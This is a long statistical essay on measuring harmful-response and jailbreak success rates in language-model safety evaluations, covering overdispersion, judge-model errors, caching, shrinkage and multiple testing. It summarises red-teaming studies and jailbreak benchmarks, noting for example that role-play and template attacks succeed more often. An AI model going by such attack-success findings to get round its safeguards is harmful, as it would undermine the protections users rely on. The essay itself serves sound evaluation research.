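In nine of the 16 harm categories, the best classifier scored below 0.67, so it may have been no better than flagging every character. Noise is a likely reason, because with 50 questions spread over 16 categories, each character answers only about three per category, too few to tell a safe character from an unsafe one.

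The labels are noisy even for the overall score. If all characters had the same true rate, between 15% and 20% of them would still land more than one standard deviation above the mean and be labeled "unsafer". No classifier can predict labels that arise by chance, so 0.81 may understate how well a profile predicts a character's true rate. But dropping the characters in between made the task easier than it would be on a platform, where about a third of all characters might fall into that range.

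According to the talk, the prediction is whether a character is less safe than its platform's average. By that definition, an "unsafer" character on LoveScape could easily give fewer unsafe answers than a "safer" one on Joyland.

### Other explanations for the rejections

Wei and colleagues treat adult content as acceptable from adult-mode characters, so they don't count those characters' unsafe answers to adult-content questions. Two characters that behave identically can therefore get different scores, but the effect is small. If one question in 16 concerned adult content, and every character had an unsafe-answer rate of 65% on all kinds of questions, the rule would lower the rate for adult-mode characters to about 61%. With half the characters in adult mode, the characters' underlying rates would have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which a test of 100 characters would rarely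 detect.

The rule also can't explain the rejections on seven of the platforms, because it was the same for every character there. According to the extended version by Wei and colleagues, Character.AI and TalkieAI allow no adult content, and five others allow it for all characters. On the nine mixed platforms, the rule can only lower the scores of adult-mode characters, yet those characters still scored higher.

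If Wei and colleagues combined the popular and random sets, that is a more serious problem. Suppose all the popular characters on a platform had a true rate of 70% and all the random ones 60%. A homogeneity test of the 200 characters would give a p-value below 0.001 about nine times in ten, even though all the characters within each set had the same rate. The rejection would be correct, but "popular characters are less safe" is a much narrower finding than "characters differ". This is unlikely to explain the results on the eight platforms without a significant gap between the sets. Testing the two sets separately would have settled the matter, since each covered all 5,000 questions.

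The choice of characters also affects the overall rate. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) avoided Character.AI's openly toxic characters, such as "Alice the Bully", because they could inflate the rate of harm. The two neutral characters it used, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, gave harmful responses 35.7% of the time.

The hardest explanation to exclude is that MD-Judge's ratings depend on a character's tone. A villain may sneer while giving the same information as a polite character, and MD-Judge may rate the villain's answer as unsafe because of the sneer. Wei and colleagues checked MD-Judge against their own labels for 500 answers, and it agreed with them on 85.2%. The precision and recall they report imply that it marked about 19% of the safe answers as unsafe.

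That is an average over all characters. Suppose two characters each give unsafe answers 55% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 88% of those answers for both. If it wrongly flags 10% of one character's safe answers and 28% of the other's, their scores will be about 0.53 and 0.61, and the 8-point gap will come entirely from the judge's errors. MD-Judge also agreed with another safety model, Qwen3Guard, on 92.1% of all answers, but tone could affect both models' judgments in the same way.

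Some evidence suggests that tone plays a part. MD-Judge assigns each unsafe answer to a harm category, and it labelled answers to questions about something else as toxic content more often on the platforms (7.7%) than for the general-purpose models (3.2%). Whether that is an error depends on the definition of harm. SALAD-Bench counts insults as harm, so a rude character is less safe by that standard even if it gives no dangerous advice. Liao and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own finding that harm rose in some chatbots once the simulated users described explicit plans. The judge may simply have been more sensitive to explicit content.

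Wei and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing the judge's error rates on villains and on ordinary characters. The 500 labelled answers probably include too few villains, so they would need to label more. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same answers in different characters' voices and see whether the ratings change.

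## Rejections that do not come from differences between prompts

A test of equal rates can reject even when every prompt has the same harmful-response rate, if the responses to a prompt depend on one another or the judge makes more errors on some prompts than on others. Both were possible in the study of chatbot characters. An evaluator can check for either problem, but needs more than one set of counts.

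### Why the counts can't show the cause

Suppose all prompts have the same long-run rate p, but any two responses to the same prompt within a run have a correlation of ρ. Yule's formula then gives the variance of a count as np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ], the same as when rates differ between prompts.

Variation between batches can also produce the same whole expected histogram as differences between prompts. In the recurring example, half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half 20%. Suppose a provider instead runs two versions of a model, with rates of 10% and 20% on every prompt, and each prompt's batch of 20 goes to one version at random. Every prompt then has a long-run rate of 15%, but the expected histogram of any single run is the same as in the recurring example. Hjort faced the same problem with the Saxon families.

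A small correlation between responses can make a test reject even when every prompt has the same rate. The ten prompts in the worked example had a dispersion factor of about 2.6. If they all had a rate of 15%, a correlation of 0.085 between responses in the same batch would be enough to explain it.

### Copies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, repeated responses to a prompt are often copies. With exact copies, ρ is 1 and the dispersion factor equals n. The homogeneity statistic X² then equals n times the number of prompts, unless all the labels are the same. With 100 prompts and 20 copies of each response, X² is 2,000 on 99 degrees of freedom, so the test strongly rejects homogeneity even though the copies add no information.

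The rejection is correct in a narrow sense, because each prompt's rate at temperature zero is either 0 or 1. But it gives no information about the rates at the temperature users get. Two prompts with the same rate at temperature 1 can give opposite results at temperature zero if their most likely openings differ slightly.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, used instructions to give models 25 personalities, tested each in eight areas of harm, and ran each test three times at temperature zero. The intraclass correlation between runs was above 0.988 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and effectively 1.000 for Qwen3.5 9B. These correlations compare success rates over 40 or 50 prompts, so some individual responses may still have changed. At a correlation of 0.988, three runs provide about as much information as 1.01 independent runs. The paper's confidence intervals for each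 model are based on 576 results per prompting method, which are three nearly identical sets of 192. If the calculation treated all 576 as independent, the intervals are about 1.7 times too narrow.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. Larsen found that refusal decisions still flipped at an average rate of 7.8%, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. The dispersion factor can therefore be somewhat below n, but the repeated responses are still far from independent.

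### Caches and seeds

Copies can also appear at normal temperatures. Some software keeps a cache, which stores the response to a request and returns it whenever the same request arrives again. An evaluator who sends a prompt 20 times then gets one response and 19 copies. If all 100 prompts have a rate of 15%, about 15 of them will show 20 harmful responses and the rest none, exactly as if 15 prompts accounted for all the harm. (The "prompt caching" that many providers offer doesn't cause this problem, because it reuses only the processing of the prompt and still draws a new response.)

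A fixed seed has the same effect. The seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, and the same prompt with the same seed and settings normally gives the same response. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their benchmark settings for Llama 2, and say they kept the other settings when they sent 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. If every call had used that seed, they would have collected 100 copies of each response. But the responses evidently varied, because all 50 single responses in the benchmark contained a stock refusal phrase, while over 100 tries every request got at least one response without such a phrase.

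Evaluators can usually detect copies by searching for identical texts. Short refusals may match by chance, but two long answers drawn independently at a normal temperature almost never match word for word.

A script might also use seeds 1 to 20 for every prompt. Responses to the same prompt then differ, but the seventh responses to any two prompts start from the same random numbers. If this makes the model comply with or refuse different prompts together, their counts of harmful responses will be too similar, and a test may miss real differences.

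### Shared conversations and changing models

When an evaluator asks a character several questions in one conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next one. A model that has just complied may be more likely to comply again. Suppose 100 identical characters have an unsafe rate of 65%, and each answers 50 questions in a conversation of its own. The correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring answers, 0.04 between answers two apart, and five times smaller with each further step. The average correlation over all pairs is only about 0.01, but the dispersion factor is 1.49, and the homogeneity test rejects nearly nine times in ten.

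The order of the answers, which the counts discard, can help distinguish correlation between neighbouring answers from lasting differences between characters. In this example, most of the correlation is between neighbouring answers, so the dispersion factor is already 1.44 after the first ten questions. Lasting differences that produced a factor of 1.49 after 50 questions would produce only 1.09 after ten. It is simpler to start a new conversation for each question, as Wei and colleagues did.

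A provider may also replace the model during the run. Suppose the old version has a rate of 10% on every prompt, the new one has a rate of 20%, and the change comes halfway through. If the evaluator collects all 20 responses to one prompt before starting on the next, the first 50 prompts get the old version and the last 50 get the new one. The counts look just like those from a single model with a rate of 10% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half, and the test rejects about 75% of the time.

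The evaluator can avoid this by sending every prompt once, then every prompt a second time, and so on. Each prompt then gets ten responses from each version, for an expected count of 3. The count's variance is 10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.5, slightly below the binomial value of 2.55. Sending all 2,000 requests in random order works nearly as well and also protects against changes that come and go.

### Running the prompts again

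The most direct check is to test the same prompts again in a separate run and correlate the two sets of counts. The counts will tend to be positively correlated if the differences between prompts are lasting, and uncorrelated if the differences come from something that happened in one run.

The expected correlation follows from the variance formula. When responses are independent apart from lasting differences, the covariance between a prompt's two counts is n² Var(θ), or n²ρp(1−p). Each count has a variance of np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]. Dividing one by the other gives

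correlation = nρ / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Clustering that is specific to each run predicts a correlation of about zero, however large the dispersion factor. Here are the predictions when half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half 20%:

| Responses per prompt in each run | Dispersion factor | Correlation if differences last | Correlation if they are specific to a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
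| 20 | 1.37 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 200 | 4.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

With 20 responses per prompt, lasting differences of this size can produce a correlation of only 0.29, so the evaluator should compare the observed correlation with 0.29 rather than with 1. A value clearly between 0 and 0.29 suggests that both causes contribute.

The check needs many prompts. In the ten-prompt example, the predicted correlation is 0.65, but the observed value could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Two unrelated runs of ten prompts would show a correlation above 0.5 about 7% of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.1, which is usually small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.29 from zero.

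*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared two runs of 400 harmful requests on two Qwen 2.5 models, with 30,000 responses per request in one run and 10,000 in the other. The requests' log success rates had a correlation between runs of 0.85 for the 3B model and 0.96 for the 7B model, so most of the differences between requests persisted. If the responses were independent, chance alone would leave the correlation very close to 1 with samples this large, so 0.85 suggests some clustering within a run. A likely reason is that the 30,000 responses to each request came from only 100 variants of it, with 300 responses per variant.

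The second run must be independent of the first, so the evaluator should clear any cache, use new seeds and shuffle the order of the prompts. In another experiment, Biroli excluded 50 of the 2,000 attempts per request from the second run because they had the same seeds as attempts in the first.

Splitting one run in half is not a substitute. Both halves may share a conversation or a model version, so clustering within the run makes them correlate too. (The formula above is known in psychological testing as the Spearman–Brown formula. Biroli uses it with split halves for a different purpose, to estimate how much of the variation between variants is sampling noise.)

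A rerun also won't expose every problem, because some persist across runs. Two runs at temperature zero will agree almost perfectly, and a judge that misclassifies the responses to a certain prompt will probably do so again.

### A judge with constant errors

Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. A prompt with a true rate of θ_i then has an observed rate of

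sθ_i + f(1−θ_i) = f + (s−f)θ_i

Nguyen and colleagues give the same relation for a benchmark's overall success rate. If s and f are the same for every prompt, prompts with equal true rates also have equal observed rates, so constant errors can't create differences between prompts.

Labeling errors that occur at the same rates on every prompt shrink real differences between prompts. If the labeler flags a share s of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, the errors multiply the gap between any two prompts' rates by s − f. With s = 90% and f = 5%, true rates of 10% and 20% become observed rates of 13.5% and 22%. For 100 prompts, half at each rate, with 20 responses each, the dispersion factor falls from 1.37 to 1.24, and the power of the homogeneity test falls from roughly 75% to 45%. If s equals f, the labels carry no information and the differences disappear.

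### A judge whose errors depend on the prompt

If the judge's false-positive rate f varies between prompts, a test can reject even when no response is harmful. Suppose a model always refuses all 100 prompts, but for half of them it explains at length what it is refusing. The judge wrongly flags 10% of the responses to those prompts and 2% of the responses to the others. With 20 responses per prompt, the dispersion factor is 1.54 and the homogeneity test rejects about 90% of the time. Rerunning the experiment gives a correlation of about 0.37 between the two runs' per-prompt flag rates, the same as if the model's true harmful-response rates were 10% and 2%.

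Differences in s can also make the observed rates differ when the true rates are the same. If every prompt has a true rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses on one topic but only 50% on another, the observed rates are 18% and 10% even without false alarms.

Judges' error rates seem to vary this much. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that sends a model batches of attack prompts and scores the responses, mostly with fixed rules such as keyword matching. When they had a language-model judge score the same responses, it disagreed with Garak's scores on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

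Erez and colleagues then used another language model as a reference for those 22 categories. Its labels matched a human's on 93% of 200 responses. Measured against this reference, the accuracy of Garak's default scoring ranged from 2% to 100% across categories. The language-model judge was more accurate overall (89% against 72%), but its accuracy also varied by category, from 59.5% to 100%. Differences between categories may therefore largely reflect scoring errors.

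### What hand checks found

Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses from Llama 2 for each of 50 requests, and the share of requests that succeeded at least once depended heavily on the judge. It was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under a trained classifier, 50% under a language-model judge, and about 42% in an informal review by one of the authors. That reviewer used only subjective judgment, but largely agreed with the language-model judge on the cases it had counted as successes. Some responses that other judges accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request.

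A request counts as a success if any one of its tries is marked as a success, so a few false alarms can have a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would mark about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries, even if no response was harmful. If every request had the same success rate of 0.7% per try, about half would still have at least one success in 100 tries, so a result of 50% does not mean that half the requests are dangerous and half are safe.

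Two judge models, Granite Guardian and a classifier from HarmBench, labelled 4 million responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to the 400 requests. Granite flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' labels, set aside 37 unclear cases, and weighted the rest to represent the full set. Only 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful (95% confidence interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier (70% to 86%).

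Granite's errors also depended on the request. On the 20 requests that were hardest to break, only 2 of the 97 checked responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to those requests. The audit's proportions imply a rate of about 3.9% for the other 380. Most of the gap in Granite's counts between the hardest requests and the rest therefore comes from false alarms. Because these errors would recur in a second run, the correlation of 0.85 doesn't show that the requests differ that consistently in real harm.

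The audit also found 3 harmful responses among 96 that neither judge had flagged. At that rate, the judges may have missed about 119,000 harmful responses among the 3.8 million they left unflagged, while at least one of them caught about 29,000. If so, Granite would have caught about one in six harmful responses. This estimate is very rough because it is based on three responses, but even if the rate were 1%, the lower end of Biroli's interval, the judges would have missed more harmful responses than they caught.

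On these figures the true rate would be about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4%, even though most of Granite's flags were wrong. A judge's overall rate matching the rate from human labels is therefore poor evidence that the judge is accurate, as Nguyen and colleagues also warn.

### Why repeated judging doesn't help much

Having the judge label each response several times removes errors only if the errors are independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models, which rated 250 items ten times each under three sets of instructions. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, which is not a safety task, and Zhang and Martinez used human labels to measure how often the models were wrong.

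On the 150 items in the easier set, the correlation ρ between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly help, because no number of them can give more information than 1/ρ independent ratings. An evaluator who counted the ten ratings as ten independent trials would find a dispersion factor between about 5.5 and 9.3 among items with the same true label.

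The correlation also biases methods that estimate a judge's errors without human labels. A latent class model treats each item's true label as unknown and infers the error rates from the pattern of ratings. The standard version assumes that the scores of items with the same true label follow a binomial distribution. But a judge that makes the same mistake ten times gives a score of 0 or 10, just like a judge that is right ten times, so the model estimates that the judge rarely errs. In all 42 combinations of judge model, instructions and item set, the latent class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate excluded the value from human labels.

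Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial with a beta-binomial, which adds one parameter for the correlation. On the easier items, this made the intervals for the false acceptance rate about twelve times as wide, and they contained the human value in 19 of 21 cases. On the harder items, they contained it in only 12 of 21. Most of those misses came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, which the model rules out by assumption. In simulations with correlations of 0.75 and 0.90, even the beta-binomial version clearly underestimated the errors.

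Human labels are more reliable, but the evaluator has to collect them separately for each group of prompts she wants to compare, because she can't tell from an average over all prompts whether f is 2% for one group and 10% for another. If she checks the judge's labels by hand on 200 harmless responses from each group, she will detect a gap of that size about nine times in ten. If she also knows s for each group, she can calculate the true rate as (observed rate − f)/(s − f). When s and f are close together, this division greatly magnifies any error in the observed rate, and the only real remedy is a better judge.

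## Measuring how much rates differ and which prompts stand out

The ten prompts of the worked example had a dispersion factor φ of about 2.6, a number that depends on how many responses each prompt got. An evaluator can remove that dependence by solving φ = 1 + (n−1)ρ for the intraclass correlation:

ρ = (φ − 1)/(n − 1)

For the ten prompts, this gives 1.61/19, or 0.085. Multiplying ρ by p(1−p), here 0.15 × 0.85, gives an estimated variance of 0.0108 for the true rates. Their estimated standard deviation is therefore 0.104, or about 10 percentage points, around a mean of 15%. The observed percentages have a larger standard deviation, 13 points, because they also contain the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

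This is a method-of-moments estimate, which sets a theoretical variance equal to the observed one. When the counts vary less than the binomial predicts, the formula gives a negative ρ, which Young-Xu and Chan set to zero.

The standard deviation is easier to interpret than ρ, which is measured relative to p(1−p). In Young-Xu and Chan's antifungal data, ρ is only 0.027, a third of its value for the ten prompts. But the average rate is 3.4% and the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points, so the drug groups differ more than the prompts do, relative to the average rate in each dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to the StrongREJECT prompts had a dispersion factor of at least 7.5 with 25 responses per prompt. That makes ρ at least 0.27 and the standard deviation at least 12 percentage points, with an average rate of 6.2%.

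Published formulas differ slightly. Young-Xu and Chan's formula for equal numbers of responses per prompt divides by the number of prompts K instead of K−1, so it gives 0.071 for the ten prompts. With 100 prompts the difference would hardly matter.

If prompts have different numbers of responses, the evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each prompt. The usual weight is n_i/(1 + ρ(n_i−1)), which equals n_i if ρ is 0 and 1 if ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.085, a prompt with 200 responses gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with 20, because 180 more responses to one prompt give no information about the others. The weights depend on ρ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so the software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing.

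### Maximum likelihood and an interval for the spread

The main alternative is to fit a beta-binomial distribution by maximum likelihood, which picks the average rate and the ρ that make the observed counts most probable. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the beta-binomial model for central statistical monitoring*, try this first and use the method of moments only when the fitting algorithm fails. In their experience, maximum likelihood performs more consistently and works well for groups of unequal size.

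For the ten prompts, maximum likelihood gives a ρ of about 0.063 and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 0.085 and 10 points from the method of moments. The moment estimate depends on squared deviations, so prompt 6, with 9 harmful responses, has a large influence on it. Maximum likelihood fits a beta-binomial, whose long right tail can accommodate a count of 9 with a smaller ρ.

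The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Young-Xu and Chan calculate standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, since a sharp peak means that nearby values fit much worse. For their drug groups, the standard error of ρ is 0.011, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.049. For the ten prompts, the same method gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.16, but ρ can't be negative in a beta-binomial. The method fails here because it assumes a symmetric peak, and with ten prompts the likelihood falls much faster to the left of the peak than to the right.

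A profile-likelihood interval avoids this. The evaluator finds the best-fitting average rate for each possible ρ, then keeps every ρ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum (half of 3.84, the 5% threshold for a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom). The ten prompts give an interval from about 0.003 to 0.23, which corresponds to a standard deviation between 2 and 17 percentage points at an average rate of 15%. The ten prompts are good evidence that the rates differ, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of how much.

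Collecting more responses per prompt would help only a limited amount. Even if the evaluator knew all ten rates exactly, they would still be ten draws from the prompts she cares about, and a standard deviation calculated from ten draws can easily be too low by almost half. Adding prompts would help much more. If 100 prompts with 20 responses each showed the same pattern of counts, the interval would narrow to roughly 6 to 11 points.

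### Giving each prompt its own intercept

Beta-binomial models get awkward when several things affect the outcome at once, such as the prompt, the model and the person who judges the response. Researchers then usually turn to mixed-effects logistic regression, which works with log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1−θ). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% has −2.2, and any number on this scale converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. In the simplest version,

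ln(θ_i/(1−θ_i)) = b + u_i, with u_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here b is the log-odds for a typical prompt, and u_i, the random intercept, is how far prompt i's log-odds are above or below b. The software estimates a single σ from all the prompts together instead of a separate free parameter for each prompt. The evaluator can add terms for the model being tested, the topic or the attack strategy, and a second set of random intercepts for the raters.

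Van Doren and Ford (2025) used a model of this kind in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They had 26 experienced testers write 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half with an image, and sent each one to four models. Another 17 people gave the 2,904 responses a total of 47,408 harm ratings. The random intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.92 for prompts and 0.66 for raters.

Those figures are easier to interpret when converted back to rates. For a combination of model and rater where the typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation below typical succeeds about 2% of the time, and one that is one standard deviation above succeeds about 43% of the time. A difference of one standard deviation between raters changes the 10% to only 5% or 18%. The success rate therefore depended far more on which prompt the tester wrote than on who judged the answer.

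The typical rate is not the average rate. On the log-odds scale the two prompts are equally far from 10%, but in percentage points one is 8 below and the other 33 above. Averaged over all prompts, the success rate in this example is nearly 20%. The ρ that would appear in the counts is about 0.33, four times the value for the ten prompts. (Some software also reports an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, which would be about 0.53 without the rater term. It is a different quantity, and putting it into φ = 1 + (n−1)ρ would give the wrong dispersion factor.)

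The 1.92 probably overstates the lasting differences between prompts, because each model answered each prompt only once and the repeated measurements are several people's ratings of that same response. If a model happened to comply with a prompt it would normally refuse, most raters would mark that response as harmful, and the regression would attribute their agreement to the prompt. Even 726 equally dangerous prompts would therefore show some spread. To separate lasting differences between prompts from chance variation in the responses, Van Doren and Ford would have needed several fresh responses per prompt and a further random intercept for each response.

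A follow-up with newer models, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same spread. It reused the 363 underlying scenarios, each with and without an image, in English and Mexican Spanish. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni and collected 52,272 ratings. The standard deviation between scenarios was 1.74 for whether an attack succeeded and 1.80 for how harmful the response was. If the typical success rate is 10%, a standard deviation of 1.74 means that scenarios one standard deviation below and above typical have rates of 2% and 39%.

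Ford and colleagues' estimates support their conclusion that the choice of scenario accounts for more of the variation than the choice of model. On the log-odds scale, the four models' success rates have a standard deviation of a little over 1, even though the overall rates range from 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.2% for Pixtral Large. But the two studies use the same scenarios and the same one-response design, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that prompts in general differ this much.

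### How much of the spread known features explain

Rates may differ between prompts partly because of features the evaluator already knows, such as topic. She can measure how much topic explains by fitting the regression with and without it and comparing the variance of the prompt intercepts. If adding topic lowers the variance from 4 to 3, topic explains a quarter of it. The remaining variance is unexplained and may come from wording or anything else she hasn't recorded.

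Van Doren and Ford's 1.92 is already a remainder of this kind, because their regression included the attack strategy, the type of harm and the way the prompt combined text and image. Some of these had clear effects. For example, role-play prompts succeeded more often than prompts that added noise or distractions. But prompts with the same labels still differed widely, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted from the labels which of them would work.

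Topic made a large difference in a recent benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Here are some of the unsafe-response rates:

| Hazard category | Prompts as written | Under attack |
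|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Each rate in the middle column comes from 192 responses, so the rates range from 3 unsafe responses (1.56%) to 39 (20.31%). After binomial noise is subtracted, the 11 baseline rates have a standard deviation of just under 6 percentage points. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because eight models answering the same 24 prompts don't provide 192 independent trials.

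Whether 6 points is a large part of the total depends on how much the individual prompts differ. If their rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, hazard category would explain less than a tenth of the variance.

Under attack, the standard deviation of the observed category rates fell from 6.3 points to 2.5. Maple and colleagues suggest that models often fail to recognize a rewritten request, so unsafe responses increase most for the hazards they otherwise refuse most reliably. The attack technique made more difference than the topic. Average unsafe-response rates were 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that use wrappers and schemas, but between 12.0% and 14.9% for several other types. How much of the spread a feature explains may therefore vary greatly between conditions.

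How Maple and colleagues chose their prompts also affects the spread. They kept only prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favoured those that most models had answered safely. This removes prompts that never or nearly always draw unsafe responses. The remaining 264 are probably more alike than the roughly 12,000 they came from, so an estimate of ρ from them wouldn't apply to the larger set.

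Some of the differences between categories may be judging errors. The automated judge missed 16.4% of the responses that humans labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe. If it had made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, it would have marked at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but the actual figure was 18.65%, even under attack. The false-alarm rate must therefore vary widely between kinds of response, and it may well vary between hazards too.

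### Testing one prompt out of ten

Prompt 6 had 9 harmful responses out of 20. If its true rate were 15%, the chance of 9 or more would be 0.0013. But the evaluator singled out prompt 6 because it had the highest of ten counts.

The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of prompts, which gives 0.013. The corrected value is close to the chance that at least one of ten prompts would show 9 or more harmful responses if all ten had a rate of 15%. Prompt 6 is still significant at the 5% level. If it had been the worst of 100 prompts, the corrected p-value would be 0.13, and 9 harmful responses would not be convincing.

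Prompt 6 supplied 9 of the 30 harmful responses behind the 15% rate, so comparing it with that rate slightly understates how much it stands out. Fisher's exact test of prompt 6 (9 out of 20) against the other prompts combined (21 out of 180) gives a p-value of 0.0006, or 0.006 after correction.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is strict when an evaluator screens hundreds of prompts and can check a false alarm in a few minutes. She may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is below 5% × k/K, and flagging the first k prompts. The limit for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's, but it rises down the list, so the procedure finds more of the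 bad prompts when there are many.

### Why the worst prompt usually looks better next time

Even if prompt 6 really is worse than the others, 45% probably overestimates its rate. A prompt can have the highest count because its rate is high, because of bad luck, or both. The luck won't carry over to a new run, so the highest counts tend to fall and the lowest tend to rise, which is called regression to the mean. A developer who patches a model against the worst prompts and then retests them will tend to see an improvement even if the patch does nothing.

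The beta-binomial model gives an estimate of how much to discount. Young-Xu and Chan point out that if a rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then after the data are in, its distribution is again a beta. With y harmful responses out of n, the new parameters are α + y and β + n − y, so the mean is

(α + y)/(α + β + n)

Desmet and colleagues give the conversions α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1−p)(1/ρ − 1). The moment estimate for the ten prompts gives α = 1.6 and β = 9.2. Using these values is like adding about 11 responses to each prompt, 1.6 of them harmful. The estimated rate is 10.6/30.8, or about 35%, for prompt 6 and 1.6/30.8, or about 5%, for prompt 8, which had no harmful responses.

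| Harmful responses out of 20 | Raw rate | Shrunken estimate, ρ = 0.085 | Shrunken estimate, ρ = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 21% | 21% |
| 9 | 45% | 35% | 32% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because every estimate moves towards the average. The share of a prompt's deviation that remains is nρ/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which is 0.65 here. This is also the expected correlation between the prompts' counts in two runs if the differences between prompts persist. If ρ were 0, every prompt's estimate would equal the average of 15%.

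Shrinkage changes the estimated rate most for prompts with few responses. At ρ = 0.085, the estimate for a prompt with 3 harmful responses out of 5 falls from 60% to 29%, while the estimate for one with 24 out of 40 falls only to 50%. Mixed-effects regressions shrink prompt intercepts similarly, but on the log-odds scale.

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can make the estimate for a particular prompt worse because it treats all ten prompts as draws from the same population. If prompt 6 is the only one that asks about weapons, the average of the other nine may be a poor guide to its rate. A regression that includes topic instead shrinks each prompt's estimate towards the average for its topic, provided there are enough prompts on that topic to estimate one. The uncertainty also remains large after shrinkage, with the model's 95% interval for prompt 6 running from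 about 19% to 52%.

The simplest remedy is to collect fresh responses to prompt 6 and ignore the original 20. Selection doesn't bias the new count, so it needs neither shrinkage nor a correction for ten comparisons. If the true rate is 35%, 20 new responses have a 58% chance of showing that it exceeds 15%, and 60 have about a 95% chance.

### A precedent from clinical trials

Those tests compared prompt 6's rate with a shared rate of 15%. If the rates of all prompts differ somewhat, a large enough sample will show that nearly every prompt differs from the average. An evaluator may instead want to know whether a prompt's rate is unusual given how much rates vary across prompts.

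Desmet and colleagues faced this problem with clinical trials that run at many hospitals, or centres. An unusual rate of missing data or side effects at one centre can indicate careless procedures or even fraud, but rates also differ a little among ordinary centres. Their method fits one beta-binomial to all the centres. For each centre, it then calculates the probability of a count at least as extreme under that distribution, doubles it to cover both high and low counts, and flags the centre if the resulting p-value is below 0.05.

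In one trial with 37 centres, about 11% of laboratory values were missing overall, but one centre was missing 165 of 866 (19%). For this centre, a binomial test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, and the beta-binomial gives 0.002. The estimated ρ was only 0.0038, but with 866 values that makes the variance more than four times the binomial variance. The binomial test would also have flagged many ordinary centres.

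Desmet and colleagues don't correct for testing 37 centres, and after a Bonferroni correction the p-value would be 0.08. They argue that a flag is a reason to look more closely, and that the p-values feed into an overall score that combines many tests. Without the correction, about 5% of ordinary centres can be flagged by chance. The same rule would suit an evaluator choosing which prompts to read first, but not one who wants to publish a claim about a particular prompt.

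For the ten prompts, which have a ρ of 0.085, the method gives prompt 6 a p-value of 0.08 and so does not flag it. Its count differs clearly from what a 15% rate would produce, but not from what could occur when rates vary this much across prompts. However, most of that variation comes from prompt 6 itself. The other nine prompts have a ρ of only about 0.011, and using them as the reference lowers prompt 6's p-value to 0.002.

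Desmet and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that at most about 5% of centres are unusual, an assumption that fails if one prompt in ten is unusual. Their simulated example has 50 centres with 50 patients each, with rates of 30% at ordinary centres and 60% at unusual ones. With two unusual centres, the method flags any centre with a count of 27 or more. With 20 unusual centres, the fitted distribution becomes so wide that the threshold rises to 39, and the method misses most of the unusual centres, whose counts average 30.

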